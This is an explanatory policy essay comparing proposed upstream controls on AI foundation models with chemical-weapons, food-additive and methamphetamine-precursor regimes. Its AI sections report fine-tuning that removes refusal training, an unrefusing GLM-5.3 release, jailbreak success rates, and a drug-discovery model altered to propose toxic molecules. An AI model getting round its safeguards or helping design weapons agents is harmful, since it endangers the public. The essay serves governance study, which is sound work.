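# Upstream controls on chemical precursors and food additives as a precedent for restricting what users can do with an AI model

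## The proposal to control AI models the way chemicals and food ingredients are controlled

Governments often limit what people can do with a dangerous material by placing duties on the companies that make or sell it. In the European Union, a firm that sells ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient also used in bombs, must check why the customer wants it. In the United States, the maker of a food additive must print directions that keep food producers within the safe limit. These are upstream controls, meaning rules or measures that apply to a product's maker or supplier to limit what downstream users do with it. Downstream users include both those who use the product themselves and those who pass it on. Some AI governance researchers propose upstream controls for AI models, citing chemicals and food as a precedent.

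### How a model loses its safeguards

The proposal concerns foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. One way to alter a model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, usually far less than the original training used, to change its behaviour or abilities. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but somebody else could undo this by fine-tuning the model again.

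*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) starts from this difficulty, with the example of an upstream developer that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons and a downstream developer that overrides that training. The paper defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that another actor built, from lone hobbyists to multinationals. The definition includes those who only add scaffolding, the software that structures how a model works through a task, without changing the model's weights.

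How much a downstream developer can change depends on how the original developer released the model. Users reach a hosted model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Monitoring, automatic filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access, as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out, so a developer cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. A host can cut a customer off, but fine-tuning can still weaken a hosted model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own interface until it acted on harmful instructions, and another in which fine-tuning on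 ordinary, harmless datasets weakened models' safeguards by accident.

By 2026, removing safeguards had become a business. On 31 August the start-up Abliteration released a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, that no longer refuses requests but keeps its reasoning and programming abilities, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The company markets it for uses that include offensive cybersecurity, and still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. The original model's safeguards were already weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from the rival developer Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

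Free versions are common as well. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That figure counts uploads and doesn't measure how capable the models are or what anyone did with them. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They suspect this is partly because press coverage tends to focus on the misuse and leave out whether anyone had modified the model.

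### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues lay out three options, which a government can combine. First, it can put duties directly on downstream developers. Second, it can require upstream developers to guard against what others may do to their models. Third, it can publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law (the law of compensation for harm) applies to people who modify models, without passing new regulation.

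Regulating modifiers directly would target those who create the extra risk, and the regulator would not need to wait for the original developer to act. But there are many modifiers. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when the article came out, many of them apparently altered copies of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A rule covering every modifier would burden small firms most, and some would ignore it because they could not afford to comply or did not expect anyone to enforce it. A modifier may also know too little about the underlying model to judge how a change has affected it.

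Upstream developers are generally well resourced and can do more. The duties that Williams and colleagues suggest for them include:

- testing how far the risk rises when others modify the model;
- watching customers' fine-tuning for data on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material;
- capping the computing power a customer may spend on fine-tuning, for instance at 10% of what the original training used;
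- know-your-customer checks, in which the supplier verifies who a buyer is and what the buyer intends;
- safety margins wide enough to absorb likely modifications.

Many large developers already say they do some of this voluntarily.

The article treats the drawbacks of this option fairly. A regulator might be unable to act against someone who modifies a model and does serious damage. A firm barred from training on prohibited data could set up a subsidiary to do it. Developers might forbid modification outright, or store customers' chat logs for long periods to prove that they comply. Many of the duties would also be impractical for open-weight models. This is a large concession, because it makes the option weaker for a model like GLM-5.3 than for hosted models, where the developer already has most of the control.

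Williams and colleagues nonetheless expect upstream rules to be necessary, partly because the third option is weak. Guidance isn't binding, and tort law acts only after harm has occurred, when the injured person may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong. Their conclusion also rests partly on the assumption that governments will regulate the developers of foundation models anyway. Rules that ignored modification would then be inadequate, because a developer could meet every requirement and someone else could quickly undo the result. They recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance at the very least. If governments regulate upstream developers, they should require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and add safeguards where feasible. Governments should also investigate whether modified models are causing harm before going further.

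### When to regulate the modifier directly

Going further would mean placing duties on some downstream developers, and Williams and colleagues sketch a test for choosing them. The regulator first checks whether the rules already cover the original model. If they do not, a developer who modifies it has no duties. If they do, the regulator checks whether that developer knowingly or intentionally made significant changes to the safeguards. Any developer who did so is covered by the rules, but might be exempt if the upstream developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

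Someone who modifies a model without changing its safeguards may still come under the rules if there are other reasons to believe the modification could have made the risk unacceptable. For example, the upstream developer may have warned against that modification, the new version may be much better at tasks that matter in high-risk fields, or the modification may have used a great deal of computing power.

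Modifiers who meet the test would have to register with the authority and state which model they changed, how, and what for. They would also have to prove that the risk is acceptable. They could show that the change does not disturb the original developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Or they could add protections of their own, such as confining the model to a restricted environment.

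The EU has since set a different threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet this criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and according to its *General FAQ*, that enforcement includes fines from 2 August 2026.

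*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. A typical job therefore falls below the Commission's one-third threshold by a factor of more than thirty. This is sensible for most modifiers, because a clinic that adapts a model to its paperwork should not have to take on the obligations of a company like OpenAI. But the threshold is in the wrong place for someone who strips out safeguards, because removing them takes little computing power and the danger has little to do with how much was used. Williams and colleagues list the failure to catch small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards among the drawbacks of any compute criterion. Their own test would catch Abliteration's model, provided that the law covered GLM-5.3 in the first place, but the Commission's threshold very probably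 would not.

商傳媒 reports that, as of September 2026, the United States had no federal policy requiring developers to build specific safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary pre-release checks did not cover open-source models.

### The precedent from chemicals and food

An appendix to the article describes three possible precedents from other industries. Two of them, medicines and aircraft, mainly concern whoever modifies the product. For example, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate covering their effect on the whole plane. The third, chemicals and food, consists of three rules that place duties on suppliers.

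The first control is buyer verification, which comes from the EU's regulation on explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Williams and colleagues write that suppliers of chemicals such as ammonium nitrate must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documentation such as a licence before the sale, and report suspicious transactions or unusually large purchases. The equivalent they draw for AI is vetting or licensing anyone who wants to modify a model significantly, and requiring the developer to report suspicious activity.

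The proposal adopts labelling from American food additive law. An approved additive is subject to strict limits for safe use, so its manufacturer must give food producers "adequate directions for use", such as the highest permissible concentration or the right storage conditions. A model developer would likewise set out safe operating parameters for those who build on the model.

The proposal takes the idea of traceability from EU food law, which follows the principle of "one step back – one step forward". Every food business must be able to identify which business supplied a product and which received it. When a contaminant is found, regulators can trace it back to its source and forward to all the final products, and the supplier often has to begin a recall. For AI, regulators might require downstream developers to record the original model and how they modified it, so that an investigator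 could trace the underlying model after a major incident. The analogy fails for recalls, because nobody can recall model weights that others have already copied.

The two food rules fit the AI problem less well than the chemical one does. They guard against error and contamination, and a food producer who reads the label has every reason to follow it, because the producer wants to sell safe food. A person who sets out to remove a model's refusals has no such motive. The explosives rule at least addresses deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues note elsewhere in the article that duties against malicious use will differ from duties against accidents, but the appendix groups the two together.

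A more serious gap is that the appendix describes duties without examining how well they work. It offers no evidence on how many bomb-makers the checks on buyers have stopped, or how many found another seller or another chemical. The precedent therefore establishes only that governments can impose such duties on suppliers, which few people would have doubted. The track records of the chemical and food regimes could help show whether the duties prevent harm, delay it or move it somewhere else.

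### What a supplier can do, and how controls leak

"Upstream control" covers some quite different measures. It helps to sort them by what the supplier actually does.

| The supplier… | With a chemical or ingredient | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| denies the item | A chemical company will not sell a bomb ingredient to the public | A developer keeps the weights, or does not release the model |
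| vets the buyer | A seller asks for a licence and a reason | A developer checks who customers are before letting them fine-tune |
| attaches conditions to use | A label gives the highest safe concentration | A licence forbids the removal of safeguards |
| alters the item | A manufacturer adds a bitter agent to industrial alcohol so that nobody drinks it | A developer trains the model to refuse, or leaves dangerous material out of its training data |

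Conditions work only if users want to obey them or expect someone to enforce them, whereas denial and alteration, when they work, do so regardless of what users want. Traceability has no row of its own because it helps an investigator learn what has already happened, and prevents nothing unless somebody can act on that information. The chemicals-and-food appendix contains no example of altering the item, which is odd because developers alter a model when they train it to refuse.

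A control leaks when the unwanted use continues despite it. Suppose a town tries to reduce graffiti by banning its shops from selling spray paint to anyone under eighteen. If an older brother buys a can for a teenager, that is diversion, the movement of a controlled item from lawful trade into unlawful or unintended use. If the teenager uses a marker pen instead, which the ban does not cover, that is substitution, a switch from a controlled input to an uncontrolled one that serves the same purpose. If a shop just outside the town starts stocking paint for the town's teenagers, that is displacement, a shift of supply or production to a place or actor that the control does not reach.

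In each case the town's own shops could truthfully report that they had sold no paint to teenagers, yet the walls might have as much graffiti as before. So figures on the controlled item are weak evidence of whether the harm has fallen.

All of these leaks have AI versions. A customer who passed the developer's checks lends out the account. A user turns to an open-weight model after a hosted one refuses a request. A developer in a country without rules releases what developers elsewhere hold back. Stripping the refusals out of a downloaded model fits none of the three very well, because the user has the model lawfully and keeps using it, but has undone the alteration. The nearest chemical counterpart is a buyer who removes the bitter agent from industrial alcohol.

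## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Nearly every country belongs to it, and the main exceptions are Egypt, Israel and North Korea. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects members' reports on their chemical industries and sends inspectors to check them. The treaty covers civilian trade because ordinary factories make many ingredients of chemical weapons for products such as ink, plastics and pesticides. The treaty places duties on governments, which pass laws that bind the companies on their territory.

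### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

Article II of the treaty counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a waterworks can keep chlorine as a disinfectant, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a government cannot justify a stockpile of tonnes of nerve agent as medical research.

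The criterion of intent is broad enough to cover chemicals not yet invented. But inspectors cannot see what a factory owner intends, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must report and which sites inspectors visit. Companies may lawfully make anything in Schedules 2 and 3, and an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends it as one, so the schedules are not a list of banned chemicals.

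The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much lawful trade there is in them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use: those that states have developed or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives and their most direct precursors. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and important precursors that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers toxic chemicals and precursors that industry may make in large quantities, even if armies have used them as weapons. Some entries name a single chemical and others cover a whole family. By the end of 2023, members had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

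The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these rules for each schedule:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on quantity | 1 tonne per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only | None | None |
| Who must declare | Facilities that make the chemicals, except laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | Sites that make, process or use more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
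| Which sites inspectors visit | All declared facilities, which also carry monitoring instruments | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | A random selection of sites above 200 tonnes a year |
| Notice and length of a visit | Set for each facility | At least 48 hours' notice; up to 96 hours on site | At least 120 hours' notice; up to 24 hours on site |
| Exports | To members only, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | To members only | To members, or to non-members with an end-use certificate |

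The checks are looser for chemicals with more lawful trade, even those that have killed people in war. A company that only buys and uses a Schedule 3 chemical does not have to declare it under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty also caps inspections of sites that make Schedule 3 chemicals or certain unscheduled ones. A country with 200 such sites can receive at most 13 of these inspections a year, and no country can receive more than 20. Without such limits, the OPCW would have to inspect a large part of the world's chemical industry.

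Inspectors also visit some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because the equipment in these plants is versatile, as the UK government (2016) explains in its guidance to companies. These visits partly guard against gaps in the lists, since inspectors consider what a plant could make.

### Thiodiglycol from the factory to the border

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink and textile dyeing, and it is also a precursor of mustard gas. It belongs to the part of Schedule 2 with the highest thresholds, 1 tonne a year for declarations and 10 tonnes for inspections. A factory in a member country that makes 12 tonnes a year would be above both thresholds.

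The factory is above the first threshold, so its government must declare it to the OPCW. The declaration gives the site's name, address and production capacity, the amounts it made, imported and exported, and the kinds of product its customers make. The government files one declaration on the past year and another on the year ahead. It must also declare an ink company that uses 3 tonnes of the factory's output, but not a workshop that uses 200 kg.

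The factory is also above the inspection threshold. Inspectors arrive with as little as two days' notice and may stay for four days. They compare the factory's records with its declaration, look at storage areas and pipework, and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. One aim is to confirm that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to a weapons programme. The ink company is below the inspection threshold, so the OPCW does not routinely check what happens to its 3 tonnes.

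The factory may export the chemical to another member country. Both governments report their yearly trade in it, country by country, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned exports to non-members such as Egypt since 2000. In its first three years, it allowed them if the buyer's government supplied an end-use certificate.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, the certificate is still enough to allow export to a non-member country. That country's government states what the chemical is for, how much there is and who will use it, and promises that nobody will pass it on or use it for a weapon. Under the UK government's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals*, a British exporter must attach the certificate to its licence application, and officials normally accept only an undertaking from the previous six months. The certificate's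 weakness is that the promise comes from a government that has not joined the treaty, and the OPCW has no right to inspect the named user.

### The Australia Group

Export controls on these chemicals are older than the Convention. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment through ordinary trade, largely from Western companies. Several governments responded by requiring export licences, but their lists differed, so a buyer turned down in one country could try another. Australia called a meeting in 1985 to make the lists consistent. That meeting led to the Australia Group, which now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

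The members of the Australia Group agree on common lists of precursors, production equipment and biological agents, and each enforces them through its own export licences. The group has no treaty, no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. A government that refuses a licence tells the others, and they agree to consult it before they approve a similar sale. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to turn to another member.

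Members also use "catch-all" rules, under which an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer wants it for a chemical weapon. These rules apply the logic of the general purpose criterion to exports, but they work only if somebody already suspects the buyer. The group's lists also include chemicals and equipment that the Convention's schedules omit. China and Russia, which have large chemical industries, are not members, and the group's controls do not apply to sales within a country.

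### How Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo and Syria got their supplies

In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat bought more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol from American and Japanese producers and sold it to Iraq. Iraq made it into mustard gas and used the gas against Iranian soldiers and against Kurdish civilians in its own territory. The United States began controlling exports of chemical weapons precursors to Iraq in 1984, but such controls depend on knowing where the goods are going. Shipments of American thiodiglycol went to European ports, then through Jordan to Iraq.

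American customs investigators uncovered the trade in 1988. Italian police arrested van Anraat the next year, but he fled to Baghdad after his release and lived there until the invasion of 2003. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and his sentence after appeals was sixteen and a half years. The prosecution came too late to protect anyone from the gas. Tighter export controls did put some pressure on Iraq, but it responded by building plants near Fallujah to make precursors itself, and the weapons programme continued until the 1991 Gulf War.

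The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo faced even fewer obstacles because it bought its chemicals at home. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had obtained tonnes of ingredients through front companies that looked like ordinary chemical dealers. Japanese law required sellers to record who bought poisonous substances, but a front company could give its own name. Export licences did not apply to sales inside Japan. The Convention was not yet in force, and Japan did not outlaw making sarin until after the attack. The clearest warning came from soil near the cult's compound, where police had found chemical traces of sarin months before the attack.

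In 2014 the British government told Parliament that British companies had exported several hundred tonnes of precursors to Syria in the 1980s, and that Syria had probably used them in its weapons programme. Britain did not control those chemicals at the time. Germany did have controls when it licensed the export of more than 100 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006. Officials accepted that the buyers had civilian uses for them, and the German government later said it had no evidence that Syria had used them in weapons. In January 2012, as Syria slid into civil war, Britain licensed two more exports there for what the applications described as industrial use. It revoked the licences that July, after new European Union sanctions, and nothing was shipped under them.

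The main court case concerned isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant that can also serve as a sarin precursor. Three Belgian companies exported 96 tonnes of it to Syria between 2014 and 2016. The Convention's schedules do not list isopropanol, but EU sanctions had required a licence for sales of the concentrated form to Syria since 2013. The companies had no licence and said they had not known they needed one, and customs officers did not stop the shipments in time. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted the companies and two of their managers of exporting without a licence. The case did not establish that any of the isopropanol went into a weapon.

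Longer lists would have done little to stop van Anraat or Aum. Van Anraat traded in a chemical that the United States already controlled, and Aum's suppliers knew what they were selling but not who was really buying it. In the Belgian case, by contrast, the sanctions covered the chemical and the destination was not hidden. The rule failed because the exporters did not apply for a licence and customs did not notice.

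### What the lists leave out

Chlorine is the most important omission from the schedules. The chemical industry makes it in enormous quantities for water treatment and plastics. United Nations and OPCW investigators found that Syrian government forces dropped it on opposition-held towns from 2014 onward. The attacks were unlawful under the general purpose criterion, but because chlorine was unscheduled, inspectors had no reason to count Syria's supply. Adding it to Schedule 3 would have created more paperwork but would not have kept it from a government that needed it to treat drinking water.

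The Novichok nerve agents show how slowly the lists change. Soviet chemists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s. A Russian chemist revealed the programme in 1992 and published details of the agents in 2008. None was on a schedule in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. A woman who later came into contact with the discarded poison died. Britain held the Russian state responsible. In 2019 the Convention's members added three chemical families and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, which the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) records as the first amendment of its kind.

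The new entries took effect in June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent, and the OPCW found that the new entries did not cover it. This looks like a clear case of substitution, although nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers chose the agent because it was unlisted. Listing Novichok agents earlier would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, since they were already illegal as weapons and a state that kept them secretly was unlikely to declare them just because they were listed.

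Secrecy also limits what inspectors can say about listed chemicals. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), and the OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) points out that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile.

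In May 2026, about a year and a half after Assad's fall, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets that had not appeared in more than a decade of declarations. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, UN Geneva (2026) reports. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) explains that the new Syrian government had promised to help the inspectors before they found the weapons. By August the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared stock, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

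### How much the lists have prevented

The Convention's greatest achievement is the destruction of the stockpiles that governments declared. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed under OPCW verification to more than 72,000 tonnes. Controls on suppliers contributed little to this, because governments already owned the weapons they destroyed. The schedules matter more after disarmament, because they make it harder for a country to secretly rebuild an arsenal through its civilian industry.

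Chemical attacks by non-state groups are also rare, at well under 1% of recorded terrorist attacks. The lists are not the only possible explanation. Guns and explosives are easier to get and use, and making a nerve agent takes ingredients, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions do not supply.

Aum offers the best evidence on which obstacle matters most, because it had money, trained chemists and tonnes of ingredients. Its plant for mass-producing sarin still never worked properly, and the sarin it released in Tokyo was impure. If a group with such resources struggled, the difficulty of the chemistry must explain a good part of why attacks are rare. The case also supports controls on supply, since a group unable to set up convincing front companies might never have got as far. Islamic State made crude mustard agent after it had seized cities in Iraq and Syria,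 where no foreign supplier or regulator could easily interfere.

The lists probably slow governments down and make small groups more likely to be discovered. Both effects are hard to quantify, because an attack that never happens leaves no record of what stopped it. The evidence is stronger for delay than for prevention, since Iraq's switch to making its own precursors is a documented response to controls.

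### What AI does to a control based on lists

The OPCW has begun to examine how well its lists will work as AI spreads through chemistry. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a working group of 15 specialists warns that thousands of chemicals closely related to known weapons agents may be about as lethal and yet fall outside current controls. AI models can search among such chemicals systematically. The group cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known weapons agents. These were only computer predictions, far from a usable weapon.

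The report identifies a similar problem with precursors. Chemists already use AI to plan how to make a molecule from simpler ones, and the same tools might find ways to make a known weapons agent from chemicals that aren't on any schedule. The working group calls such gaps "blind spots" in the verification regime. AI could make it easier to find a replacement for a controlled precursor, which used to require an expert.

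A customer of an automated cloud laboratory sends instructions over the internet, and machines at the company's site carry out the experiment. The customer may never buy a precursor or handle any equipment, so OPCW experts conclude that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture". They expect that checking who may use these services and recording what users ask for will become more important.

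The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that when the group met in September 2025, members agreed that making and handling toxic chemicals still required substantial human expertise, which limited the immediate risk from automated laboratories. But according to the final report, these laboratories are likely to become easier to use and more widely available, so the risk may not stay limited.

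The working group recommends that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals around known agents and look for routes that rely on unlisted precursors. This could identify candidates for future amendments to the schedules. It could also help with the Novichok entries, since there is little public information about those agents' properties. Members would still have to agree to close any gap, and they first amended Schedule 1 more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. A detailed map of the gaps would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the OPCW would have to guard it closely.

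The report also recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that supply AI tools, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and make these vendors aware of the risks. The OPCW should also list signs of misuse for national authorities to look for, such as unusual query patterns or the rapid design of new precursors with no clear purpose. The report suggests that vendors could verify users' identities, block requests to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

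These upstream controls on AI resemble those that Williams and colleagues propose for general-purpose models. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it would depend on governments or vendors to adopt the controls. As with open-weight models, identity checks and blocked requests would not affect people who run open-source versions of these tools on their own computers.

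## Methamphetamine ingredients in the United States, and what studies of drug-chemical controls have found

Methamphetamine is an addictive stimulant. From the 1980s, most illegal producers in the United States made it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and allergy medicines. Making these two chemicals takes a large industrial plant, so illegal producers have to get them from lawful trade. Congress tried to stop this by placing legal obligations on the companies and shops that sell the chemicals.

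The evidence on chemical controls is much better for methamphetamine than for chemical weapons, because people buy and use methamphetamine every day. American agencies record its price and purity, the number of laboratories police find, and related hospital admissions and arrests. Researchers can compare these figures before and after each new control.

### Five laws and their exemptions

Ephedrine itself replaced an earlier precursor, which motorcycle gangs on the West Coast used in the 1960s to make a weaker form of methamphetamine. According to *Methamphetamine*, a report for Congress (Franco, 2007), federal restrictions on older ingredients led producers to switch to ephedrine, which made a more potent drug.

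Congress then passed five laws on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Franco and Giommoni, 2024) describes what each law covered and exempted.

| Law | What it newly controlled | What it left out | Where producers turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, 1988 | Both chemicals in bulk form | Tablets and capsules | Ephedrine tablets |
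| Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act, 1993 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Pseudoephedrine tablets, and ephedrine combined with another medicine | Pseudoephedrine and combination tablets |
| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, 1996 | Pseudoephedrine and combination products, above 24 g per retail sale | Blister packs, which hold each tablet in its own sealed pocket | Cold medicine in blister packs |
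| Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act, 2000 | Retail sales above 9 g | Blister packs again | Cold medicine in blister packs |
| Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, 2005 | Retail sales in any packaging, with a limit of 3.6 g per customer a day | Purchases within the limit | Groups of buyers, and supply from Mexico |

The duties also became stricter. The 1988 law required companies to keep records of bulk sales, report suspicious ones and give notice of imports and exports. The 1993 law made distributors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which could cancel a registration without proving criminal intent. The 2005 law, which took effect during 2006, required sellers to keep the medicines behind the counter and buyers to show photo identification and sign a logbook.

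The exemptions kept ordinary medicines easy to buy, but methamphetamine producers could also take advantage of them. The exemption for blister packs left a gap in the controls until 2006, even though Congress revisited the subject in 2000.

After 2006 producers had no exempt form left to switch to, so they recruited more buyers. In a practice called smurfing, each member of a group buys the legal maximum at several shops, and a producer pools the purchases. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report from the audit agency of Congress, the number of laboratories, dump sites and equipment caches that police reported fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials attribute the later increase to smurfing and to a new technique for making small amounts.

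By the end of 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that could block a sale to anyone over the limit. GAO found that these systems helped police investigations but had not reduced the number of laboratories. The systems checked each buyer's identity and past purchases, and a member of a smurfing group could pass both checks.

### The action against two suppliers in 1995

The largest effect came from action against wholesalers. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies, Clifton Pharmaceuticals and Xpressive Looks International, that supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors. Franco reports that the DEA needed the powers in the 1993 law to do this.

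Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the closure as a sudden shock and tracked the drug market and users in California. The price of methamphetamine rose from about $30 to $100 a gram, and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50% and admissions for treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among arrested people fell by 55%, and felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half. Hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not change, so a general change in drug use or policing is unlikely to explain these results. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

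The price of methamphetamine returned to its previous level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their previous levels within eighteen months.

Suppose admissions halve overnight, then return to normal at a steady rate over 18 months. They would average a quarter below normal during that time, so the total avoided would equal four and a half months of ordinary admissions. That would be a substantial benefit from one enforcement action, but because the effect is temporary, it is much less than the initial 50% drop might suggest.

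Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market", as quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*. They warn that the success may be difficult to repeat for drugs whose supply is less centralised. A producer who loses one of many suppliers can go to another the same week, but in 1995 the remaining suppliers could not quickly replace the two that had closed.

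### State limits on cold medicine

By 2004 many American producers were making methamphetamine in small laboratories, using cold medicine from local shops. Oklahoma restricted sales of the medicine that year, and 34 other states had followed by 2006. Most of these laws limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to check identification and keep the medicine out of customers' reach.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, used the different starting dates to compare changes in states that had restricted sales with changes over the same months in states that had not yet done so. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. An event that affects the whole country equally, such as a federal crackdown, changes both groups by the same amount, so it does not affect the difference between them.

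The laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by an estimated 36%. The fall was largest among small laboratories, so Dobkin and colleagues put the reduction in domestic output at only about 25%. They found no rise in price after adjusting for quality, and no change in drug-related arrests or in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive. They conclude that users could get methamphetamine from outside their state, and the DEA reported that imports from Mexico were rising at the time.

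This design could miss an effect that spread across the country. Methamphetamine is sold across state lines, so if the loss of laboratories in one state slightly reduced supply everywhere, states with and without a law would have looked much the same. But the data should have shown a large fall in use if it was confined to the states with laws, and they showed no such fall.

The laws did reduce the harm that laboratories cause. Small laboratories catch fire, explode and leave toxic waste in people's homes. GAO reports that they affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. Dobkin and colleagues count the fall in the number of laboratories as a success in itself. Whether the laws worked therefore depends on which harm a government wanted to prevent.

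### How much of the effect leaked away

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, estimated how much Mexican supply offset the laws' effect on price. Economists use "import substitution" for replacing domestic goods with imports or the reverse, which here is a form of displacement.

Freylejer and Orr also used the different dates of the state laws, and looked at how the effects varied by region. The number of laboratories fell most in the middle of the country. They then built a model of the market from data on prices and laboratory seizures to estimate the cost of production and the share of imports in each region. They found that the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. The share of methamphetamine that came from Mexico rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% in the areas closest to the border,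 and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in those farthest away.

To measure the leak, one compares two price rises. One is the rise that took place, and the other is the rise that would have taken place if nobody could have switched to imports:

share of the effect lost = 1 − (actual price rise ÷ price rise without the switch to imports)

Suppose that a gram sells for $100 before the laws, and that the laws raise the domestic cost of production by 150%, which is near the middle of the estimated range. If producers passed on the whole increase and nobody could switch to imports, the price would rise by $150, to $250. Because buyers can switch, it rises by only $40, to $140. Imports have therefore cancelled 1 − 40/150, or about 73%, of the effect on price.

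Freylejer and Orr's own estimates of the share lost range from 62% to 83%. In the example, a 62% loss would leave a price rise of $57, and an 83% loss would leave about $26. They estimate that prices actually rose 30% to 35% near the border, where Mexican supply was easiest to get, and 40% to 55% in the areas farthest from it.

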